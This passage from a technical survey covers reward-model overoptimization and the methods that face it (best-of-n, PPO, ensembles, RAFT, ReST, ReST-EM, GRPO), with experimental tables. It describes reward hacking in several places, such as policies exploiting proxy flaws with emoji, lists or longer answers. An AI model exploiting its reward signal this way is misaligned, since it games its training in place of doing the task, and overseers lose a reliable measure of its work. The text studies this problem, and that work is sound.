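Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). This fraction is one half when the variances are equal, and it is always positive, so the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score.

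The true reward declines only if the proxy's errors get worse as the outputs change. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to such failures on outputs unlike the proxy's training data, and they link α to ordinary noise. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

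One example shows how irregularly the gold score can change with n on a single prompt. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the 12-million-parameter proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, so it doesn't show where those labels differ from what people want.

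### Which method overoptimizes sooner

PPO looks far less efficient than best-of-n when gold score is plotted against KL, because its score took much more KL both to peak and to decline. KL grows roughly with log n for best-of-n, while under PPO it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the previous policy instead of the base model.

Later work supports the finding about efficiency. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given KL. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the gain in reward equals the KL penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences between the policy and the base model in both directions. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ√(2 KL), which helps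 explain why the square root of KL is a natural scale.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit from base-model samples alone and compared it with real runs on summarization (a 1-billion-parameter model) and safety (a 7-billion-parameter model). Best-of-n, with up to 10,000 samples, stayed on or near the limit throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) fell well short at every KL tested, even after an extensive search over training settings. They scored the outputs with a learned reward model and did not check whether true reward declined, so their result concerns efficiency and not overoptimization.

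Comparing methods at equal KL is fair if a developer wants to stay close to the base model for its own sake. But KL is a misleading measure of how hard a method has optimized the reward, and Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use it to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, if it starts to open every answer with a greeting that the base model uses once in a thousand answers, that alone adds 6.9 nats of KL, and the reward may not change at all. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

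Plotting the gold score against the proxy score removes this problem, because both methods optimize the proxy score. The two methods look much more alike on that plot. At first, PPO has a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaks higher.

Whether best-of-n or PPO exploits the reward model sooner depends on how optimization is measured. Best-of-n does so sooner per nat of KL divergence. PPO does so sooner per unit of proxy reward at first, but it eventually reaches a higher peak in true reward. I would not rely heavily on the height of that peak, since the PPO runs mostly used default settings and all came from one family of models.

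### What a KL penalty adds

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues gave PPO an explicit KL penalty and varied its strength. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It affected the gold score much as early stopping would, because training settled at a lower KL, with about the same gold score that an unpenalized run has at that KL.

This finding fits the derivation of the KL-regularized optimum, which shows that the optimum gives the best trade-off for the reward in the formula, which is the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and a comparison on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, covered later, had a contrary result.

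*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that a penalty is critical with a learned reward model, which is reliable only near its training data, but may be unnecessary and even restrictive when a program can verify the answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, then when one overrates an output, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

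They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a bad answer gets scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, while a decent one gets 0.8 from every model. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1 compared with 0.8. But its minimum is 0, and with a multiplier of 0.5 its variance-penalized score is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the decent answer ranks higher under both of these methods, with a score of 0.8.

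For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, they raised it by about 75%. A reader would notice less improvement than these percentages suggest, since in the noisy case the ensembles' answers beat the single models' answers in only about 58% of comparisons.

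Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold score.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model to generate the preferences, which may make errors easier to average away than with human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind that Coste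 and colleagues used. On a summarization task with best-of-n, the win rate over the base model was 90% for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

PPO moved much further from the base model and still exploited flaws shared by every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers came to be lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. No way of combining the reward models' scores helps much with such flaws, because they all overrate the same outputs.

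They also object to estimating the trade-off between reward and KL from checkpoints along a single run, as Coste and colleagues did. A checkpoint may not have the highest reward achievable at its KL, and longer training under a suitable penalty might find a better policy. The same objection applies to the PPO curves of Gao and colleagues.

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains both results. As an ensemble grows, the true reward of the optimally trained policy approaches what the average reward model would give, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the ensemble's size. This matches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors cancel on average, but a larger ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with language models that judge solutions to GSM8K problems.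 Using several judges made training smoother than using one, but late in training their combined reward kept rising while the true accuracy fell.

### Retraining the reward model

Instead of guarding a fixed reward model, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with unchanged coefficients, each contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

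R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With the illustrative PPO coefficients, four rounds would raise the score at 55 nats from 1.11 to about 2.6.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design. The benefit was clearest beyond about 200 nats from the base model, where the first round's gold score collapsed below zero while policies from later rounds stayed above it.

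The best recipe trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the base model every round. The formula instead assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Their results support retraining, but not the formula's estimate of how much it helps.

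### How much preference data supports how much optimization

Training the reward model on more comparisons also delays the fall in true reward, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing law. In their model the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the base model is at most

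σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside that set. The gain therefore cannot exceed what one would get by picking the best of those 2pM. Moving further from the base model than log(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

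They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M fitted the best gold score over all values of n with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for the square root of M. The square root of log M fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies with clean labels. Returns to data clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain.

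Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they reweighted base-model samples exponentially by their proxy reward instead of using reinforcement learning. This reweighting gives the distribution that PPO with a KL penalty is meant to reach. Trained policies fall well short of that distribution, so the law still needs to be tested on policies trained with PPO.

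## Repeated filtering and fine-tuning: RAFT and ReST

A developer can repeat filtered fine-tuning over several rounds. Each round samples outputs from the current model, ranks them, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Repeating this can make the model very different from the base model.

Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference training, and he lists Llama 2's chat models among those trained with it. Papers often don't explain how they choose which outputs to keep. Keeping the highest-scoring answers overall can drop some prompts, which keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five highest-scoring answers include two to one prompt and none to another. Choosing the best answer to each prompt is also safer when the reward model was trained on comparisons between answers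 to the same prompt, because its scores may not be comparable across prompts.

### Expert iteration and STaR

The loop comes from game playing. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a program to play the board game Hex by *expert iteration*. A slow expert, a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations, chooses moves, and a fast apprentice, a neural network, learns to imitate them. The apprentice then strengthens the expert by guiding its next search. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against plain search, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

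Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned stronger play with fewer network evaluations and improved steadily in all five runs. However, their expert could look ahead at an opponent's replies, whereas most filtering methods for text and images have a much weaker expert because they only score finished outputs.

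Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to reasoning in language models. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The new model then produced the next training set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

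Questions that the model never answers correctly contribute nothing to this loop, so progress eventually stops. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and removed the hint before training. This supplies harder examples, but the reasoning may be a rationalization. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that this method produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The loop can also damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, reports that this damage is often substantial.

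### Why gentle rounds add up

If a model learns the best-of-n distribution perfectly in every round, k rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ. If F is the probability that a base-model output scores no higher than some value, that probability becomes Fⁿ after one round. The second round starts from Fⁿ and produces (Fⁿ)ⁿ, which is F raised to the power n², and after k rounds the exponent is nᵏ.

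The next table applies repeated best-of-2 to the toy model, in which the reward model prefers C and people value only B.

| Round | Equivalent to | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 2 | best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 3 | best-of-8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
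| 4 | best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

Every round makes the same mild selection between two samples, but after the fourth, the model is worse than it was at the start. Five perfect rounds of best-of-8 use only 40 samples per prompt and match best-of-32,768, which is about 9.4 nats from the base model. Real fine-tuning learns each round imperfectly, so treating k rounds of best-of-n as best-of-nᵏ is an idealization, and the experiments differ widely in how close they come to it.

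### RAFT on a dialogue model

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested the loop on both text and images. For dialogue, they started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred answers in a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and agreed with about 75% of held-out human preferences. In each round, the policy generated 8, 16 or 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it for two passes on the best answer to each prompt.

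The RAFT paper compared RAFT with PPO on held-out prompts. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the preferred answers in the test data, so lower is better. The last two columns show how varied the model's own answers are.

| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Distinct words per 100 words | Share of word pairs that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 59.7 | 25.0% |
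| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 59.7 | 26.2% |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 59.8 | 26.5% |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 60.5 | 26.3% |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 61.1 | 25.8% |

RAFT preserved fluency better than PPO. At nearly the same reward, perplexity rose by 0.14 with best-of-8 RAFT and by 0.69 with PPO with the weaker penalty. RAFT had this advantage only at rewards above about 1.85. Dong and colleagues note that the first rounds of fine-tuning change the model substantially, so PPO may be preferable when a developer wants only a slight change.

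Neither method clearly reduced diversity, but these RAFT runs sampled at a temperature of 1.0 (higher temperatures make sampling more random). At 0.7, best-of-8 RAFT produced only 58.1 distinct words per 100, fewer than the base model, with slightly higher reward. This is probably because sampling at a low temperature favours outputs that are already likely, and training on those samples builds the preference into the weights.

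People preferred best-of-32 RAFT to the PPO model with the stronger penalty on 66 of 100 prompts, and preferred PPO on 14. They preferred RAFT to the other PPO model by 44 to 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison favours RAFT because Dong and colleagues trained all of the model's weights with it, but only a small set of added weights with PPO, which has to hold four models in memory at once. They also kept most of PPO's default settings. On the same hardware, RAFT took 5 to 7 hours and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. These results are good evidence for using RAFT when computing resources are limited, but they do not show that it is better than a well-tuned policy gradient method. Later tests on mathematics problems compared RAFT with GRPO.

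In this experiment, the model learned much less than the nᵏ rule allows. The base model's best-of-32 answers had a mean reward of 3.43, which a perfect learner would match after one round. After 10 to 12 rounds and roughly 700,000 sampled answers, the trained model's single answers averaged 2.29 on new prompts. Differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain part of the gap, but the effects of the rounds clearly did not multiply as they do in the toy model.

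Dong and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from each answer's reward before ranking, which kept the policy closer to the base model but made little difference to quality. With best-of-8, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 lowered the mean reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and left perplexity almost unchanged.

Filtering can teach a model only what the samples contain, but those samples can come from another model. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model weaker than LLaMA, gained more from LLaMA's better samples than from its own. Training GPT-Neo on its own selected answers raised its mean reward from −1.23 to 0.21, while training it instead on answers selected during LLaMA's run raised it to 0.74.

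### Can people catch reward hacking in the filtered data?

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT makes reward hacking easier to catch, because each round produces a dataset that people can inspect before the model learns from it. Their evidence is a single incident in an early version of the dialogue experiment, when the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the symbol "#", and the policy soon used them throughout its answers. The researchers noticed the problem because the diversity of the filtered data fell rapidly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected answers.

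The incident is better evidence that RAFT makes problems easy to fix than that it helps catch them early. The policy's outputs had already begun to collapse when the problem was noticed, and a PPO trainer could compute the same diversity statistics on its rollouts. But RAFT's separate filtering step let Dong and colleagues remove the bad examples without retraining the reward model.

The time available for inspection can be short. In the earlier example, a flaw appears once in 10,000 base-model answers and gets the top score. If the model learns the best-of-32 distribution perfectly in each round, the flaw appears in 0.3% of the first round's filtered data, or about 7 of 2,048 answers. It appears in 10% of the second round's data and 96% of the third's. A reader who checks 100 answers per round would probably miss it in the first round and notice it in the second, one round before it appears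 in nearly every answer. If the model learns more slowly, people have more time to notice the flaw.

When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the reward scores, PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while best-of-32 RAFT changed little. RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so an error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally has no effect.

Consistent reward errors do affect RAFT. In one experiment, the 3-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward and smaller models served as proxies. Both RAFT and PPO overoptimized the proxies. With a 124-million-parameter proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak in true reward than PPO, but then lost a significant part of it. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and its later decline was much smaller.

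Dong and colleagues did not test whether someone reading the filtered data would have noticed this decline, and a gradual loss of quality is harder to see than stray emoji. They found that the true reward usually fell once the proxy reward had levelled off or begun rising more slowly, so they recommend stopping early.

### RAFT on Stable Diffusion

For images, Dong and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes poor pictures at a resolution of 256 × 256. The reward was a network's prediction of how attractive people would find a picture. They used ten object names as prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog". RAFT kept about one image in 20.

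On these prompts the mean aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14. A separate score for how well images matched their prompts, which RAFT did not optimize here, rose from 23.4 to 27.3. Images also improved for object names outside the training set.

For diffusion models, Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method, instead of PPO. DDPO reached similar scores but took 415 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 8.4 for RAFT. They attribute the roughly fiftyfold difference to DDPO treating every denoising step as a decision, whereas RAFT treats the whole image as one choice. A single task with ten prompts is a narrow basis for such a large ratio, and they report neither diversity measurements nor human ratings for these images.

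Repeated rounds took the image model well beyond what its first round of selection could achieve. The base model's aesthetic scores had a standard deviation of 0.44. If they were normally distributed, best-of-20 would have a mean of about 5.5, and reaching 6.14 would take roughly best-of-2,000. The dialogue model, by contrast, never matched its first round of selection. Ten short prompts are presumably much easier to learn than thousands of conversations.

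Dong and colleagues also used RAFT at 512 × 512 resolution, with a text-matching score as the reward, for prompts where the model's images had the requested style but lacked the requested objects. Their example images match the prompts better after RAFT, but they report no measurements or comparison with DDPO.

### ReST: several filters for one batch

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and RAFT uses each batch for only one round of selection. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) reuses each batch for several rounds. In a *Grow* step, the current policy generates many outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. In each *Improve* step, training continues on only the outputs that score above a threshold. The threshold rises from one Improve step to the next, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each step uses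 a smaller, higher-scoring subset. After several Improve steps, the latest policy generates a new batch.

Raising the threshold makes selection stricter without requiring new samples. In the toy model, a threshold of 0.5 keeps B and C, for a true reward of 0.75, which drops to zero when a threshold of 1.5 keeps only C. To limit drift, Gulcehre and colleagues mix the original human translations into the training data, subject to the same threshold.

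"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" tested ReST on machine translation, with a learned reward model that scores a translation without a human reference. The German-to-English experiment used a small translation model and sampled 100 translations per sentence. The next table gives mean rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Mean reward | Sampled translations |
|---|---|---|
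| Supervised base model | 70.9 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one batch, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one batch, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two batches, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |

The unfiltered run separates the effect of selection from that of extra training on the model's own outputs. Training on the first batch gained 6.9 points with filtering but only 1.0 without it. Lambert recommends a similar check, training on randomly chosen outputs to see whether the reward model contributes anything.

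PPO raised the reward by only 0.7 points, while its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8. ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues read PPO's drop as possible reward hacking. PPO's small gain suggests that this was a weak run, so the result is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned PPO would do.

ReST was also prone to overoptimization. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the base model, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model generalized less well as the policy moved away from the model that had produced the original samples, a problem that the stable BLEU score did not reveal.

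They had also tested the reward model directly on handmade examples, such as repeated or reordered sentences. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score, regardless of the translation's quality. Unlike inspection of filtered data, such tests can reveal a flaw before any policy has learned to exploit it.

### ReST-EM: filtering as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems with a verifier and called the result ReST-EM. EM stands for *expectation-maximization*, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating unobserved variables and refitting a model to those estimates.

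The goal is to raise the log of the success rate p, the probability that the policy π answers a problem correctly. Let q be any distribution that produces only correct answers. Then

log p ≥ −KL(q ‖ π).

The E-step holds π fixed and picks the q that maximizes the right-hand side. That q is the policy's distribution over correct answers, which sampling and filtering produce. It multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1/p, so its KL divergence from π is log(1/p) and the two sides are equal. The M-step holds q fixed and changes π to reduce KL(q ‖ π), which is the same as supervised training on the filtered answers. Neither step can lower the bound, so an exact round cannot reduce the success rate on the problem.

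If the success rate p is 0.2, the E-step's distribution q makes each correct answer five times as probable, and the bound is log 0.2, or −1.61. A perfect M-step would raise the bound to zero and the success rate to 1, so a second round would change nothing. Further rounds matter because real training fits q imperfectly and the improved model may solve problems that earlier produced no correct samples. The guarantee does not extend to new problems.

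The same framework covers other methods if the E-step changes. Weighting outputs by exp(r) gives reward-weighted regression, keeping only outputs above a reward threshold gives ReST, and generating outputs with tree search gives expert iteration.

Easy problems yield many correct answers and would dominate the training data, so Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem, out of 32 samples for mathematics and 64 for code.

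Like STaR, ReST-EM restarts fine-tuning from the base model in each round. In an experiment with a version of Google's PaLM 2, restarting did about as well as continuing from the previous round's model on the coding task used for training, and substantially better on HumanEval, a coding test outside the training data. Restarting prevents side effects of fine-tuning from building up in the weights over successive rounds, but it does not cancel the nᵏ effect, because the latest policy still generates the training samples.

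ReST-EM raised the small PaLM 2 model's test accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by 5.9 percentage points and the large model's by 6.3. On introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Training on the models' own solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets covered the same problems with one solution each. Singh and colleagues did not compare ReST-EM with a policy gradient in these tests.

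The large model showed no major decline on any of 23 varied reasoning tasks. Its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1. With a majority vote over 64 samples per problem, its MATH accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 44.0% for the base model.

Repeating the loop helped on MATH. The large model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. Fresh samples from an improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one. Later work from 2026 also tests three rounds of filtering, on counting problems.

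Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not keep pace. On MATH, with 7,500 training problems, most of the gain came in the first round. On APPS, with 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered accuracy on both the APPS test set and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. Even with a verifier that is hard to exploit, then, a model can overfit if training continues for too many rounds.

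## RAFT and GRPO on mathematics problems

When a program can check the final answer, filtering and policy gradients both use the same information about whether each rollout is correct. The main difference is that policy gradients also learn from the wrong answers, so mathematics problems are useful for measuring how much those answers contribute.

### Expert iteration and PPO in 2024

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared three methods on Meta's Llama 2 models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. Expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per question, fine-tuned the pretrained model on the distinct correct ones, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. PPO sampled four solutions per question and trained on both correct and incorrect ones. Return-conditioned training labelled each step of a solution "good" or "bad" based on how often continuing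 from it led to the right answer. The model learned to write steps that matched a given label, and at test time the researchers gave it the "good" label.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. SVAMP is another set of simple word problems.

| Test and starting model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 7B | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
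| GSM8K, pretrained 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, pretrained 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, pretrained 7B | 6 | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, pretrained 13B | 5 | 69 | 51 |

Starting from the fine-tuned models, return-conditioned training reached 45% and 51%, below expert iteration, even though it was trained on solutions generated by the best expert-iteration model.

Starting from the fine-tuned models, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day because PPO's memory needs slowed it down. When expert iteration started from the pretrained models and used 4 samples per question instead of 96, it needed about as many rollouts as PPO on GSM8K and lost only a few points of accuracy.

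Havrilla and colleagues give two reasons why the methods performed so similarly. First, nothing outside the model adds randomness when it writes text. A winning move in a game of chance may have been lucky, but a correct solution is correct every time the model writes it, so imitating successes works well. Second, no method explored much. The share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts levelled off early in training. For the 7B model, it reached 76% with light supervised fine-tuning alone, 77% with PPO and 80% with expert iteration. If every method mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, a more sophisticated update offers little benefit.

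### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, short for *group relative policy optimization*, replaces PPO's value function, a second network about as large as the policy, with a comparison among answers to the same prompt. It samples G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G and gives every token of answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

This advantage goes into PPO's clipped objective, often with a KL penalty added.

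When a verifier marks each answer correct or wrong, GRPO's advantages depend only on the share s of the group that is correct. A correct answer gets √((1 − s)/s) and a wrong one gets −√(s/(1 − s)), so the rarer outcome has the larger weight. If one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If three are correct, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73.

When GRPO samples a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of four, 88% of prompts give the model something to learn from if its success rate is 50%, but only about 19% do if it is 5%.

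### A small gap on two models

Xiong and colleagues tested how much GRPO improves on simple filtering. They took prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese high-school exercises to international olympiad problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems from the policy and updated it several times on those 4,096 answers. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, and tuned the settings of every method.

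The table shows the mean accuracy, in percent, on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen 7B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce (+1 or −1, no baseline) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

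Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement over the base model on Qwen and 84% on LLaMA, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the top three methods. On LLaMA, RAFT beat Reinforce, so training on wrong answers does not always help.

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio ρ and clipping margin ε to RAFT because each batch is used for several updates, during which the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. For every token of a correct answer, plain RAFT maximizes log π, while RAFT++ in effect maximizes the smaller of ρ and 1 + ε.

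Using the ratio ρ without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, and the formula suggests that feedback is the cause. The gradient of ρ is ρ∇log π, so a token whose probability has doubled gets twice the weight it would get in plain RAFT, and its weight grows as its probability rises further. Plain RAFT avoids this feedback by giving every token a weight of 1, and clipping limits it by removing the tokens whose probability has risen most. Xiong and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Clipping may be rare, as earlier work had argued, but it acts where the policy has moved far from the one that produced the sample, and unlimited updates there can destabilize training.

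### Why correct answers alone stop helping

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, and its KL divergence from the base model also grew faster. Around iteration 100, after about 400,000 rollouts, its progress slowed, and GRPO later overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues trace the slowdown to entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models, a drop researchers call *entropy collapse*, and improvement slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so it seldom finds new ones to learn from.

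Xiong and colleagues also changed the upper clipping margin, which gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that low entropy contributed to the slowdown. With a margin of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping blocks further increases from that batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens most. Raising the margin to 0.28 kept LLaMA's entropy steadier and gave RAFT++ a higher reward late in training. So at least part of the slowdown comes from lost variety, which a trainer can reduce without adding wrong answers to the training data.

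Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. Training on correct answers raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy then levelled off and fell below that of the other methods, and entropy dropped sharply. Training on wrong answers kept entropy close to the base model's and gave accuracy competitive with GRPO's. Entropy under GRPO and PPO was between these two levels.

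The proposed explanation starts with how one update changes the next-token probabilities. Raising the probability of a token from a correct answer lowers the probability of every other token, including those that would have led to a different correct solution. Lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer raises the probability of the alternatives, with larger increases for those that were already more likely.

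This account is incomplete because the two kinds of training take the same average step on fresh samples, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average step. The difference must come from the randomness of finite samples, reusing batches, or how each method scales its updates.

Sampling noise alone can make filtered fine-tuning collapse onto one solution method. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, half the time with algebra and half the time with a diagram. If three of the four solutions in a batch happen to use algebra, filtered fine-tuning makes algebra more likely in the next batch. Both methods earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't correct this shift, and the model can drift until one method has almost disappeared. Filtered fine-tuning keeps changing the model even though it already solves the problem. Training on wrong answers makes no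 update here because there are no wrong answers, and neither does GRPO, because all four answers receive the same reward.

Wrong answers are not enough by themselves either. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models and got less encouraging results:

- On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind of answer raised the reward, but using both worked better.
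- On a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on correct answers taught the model to guess without reasoning, while training on wrong answers made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

A correct verifier does not remove every shortcut, because the filter keeps lucky guesses, whose final answers are correct.

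### Prompts with no correct answer

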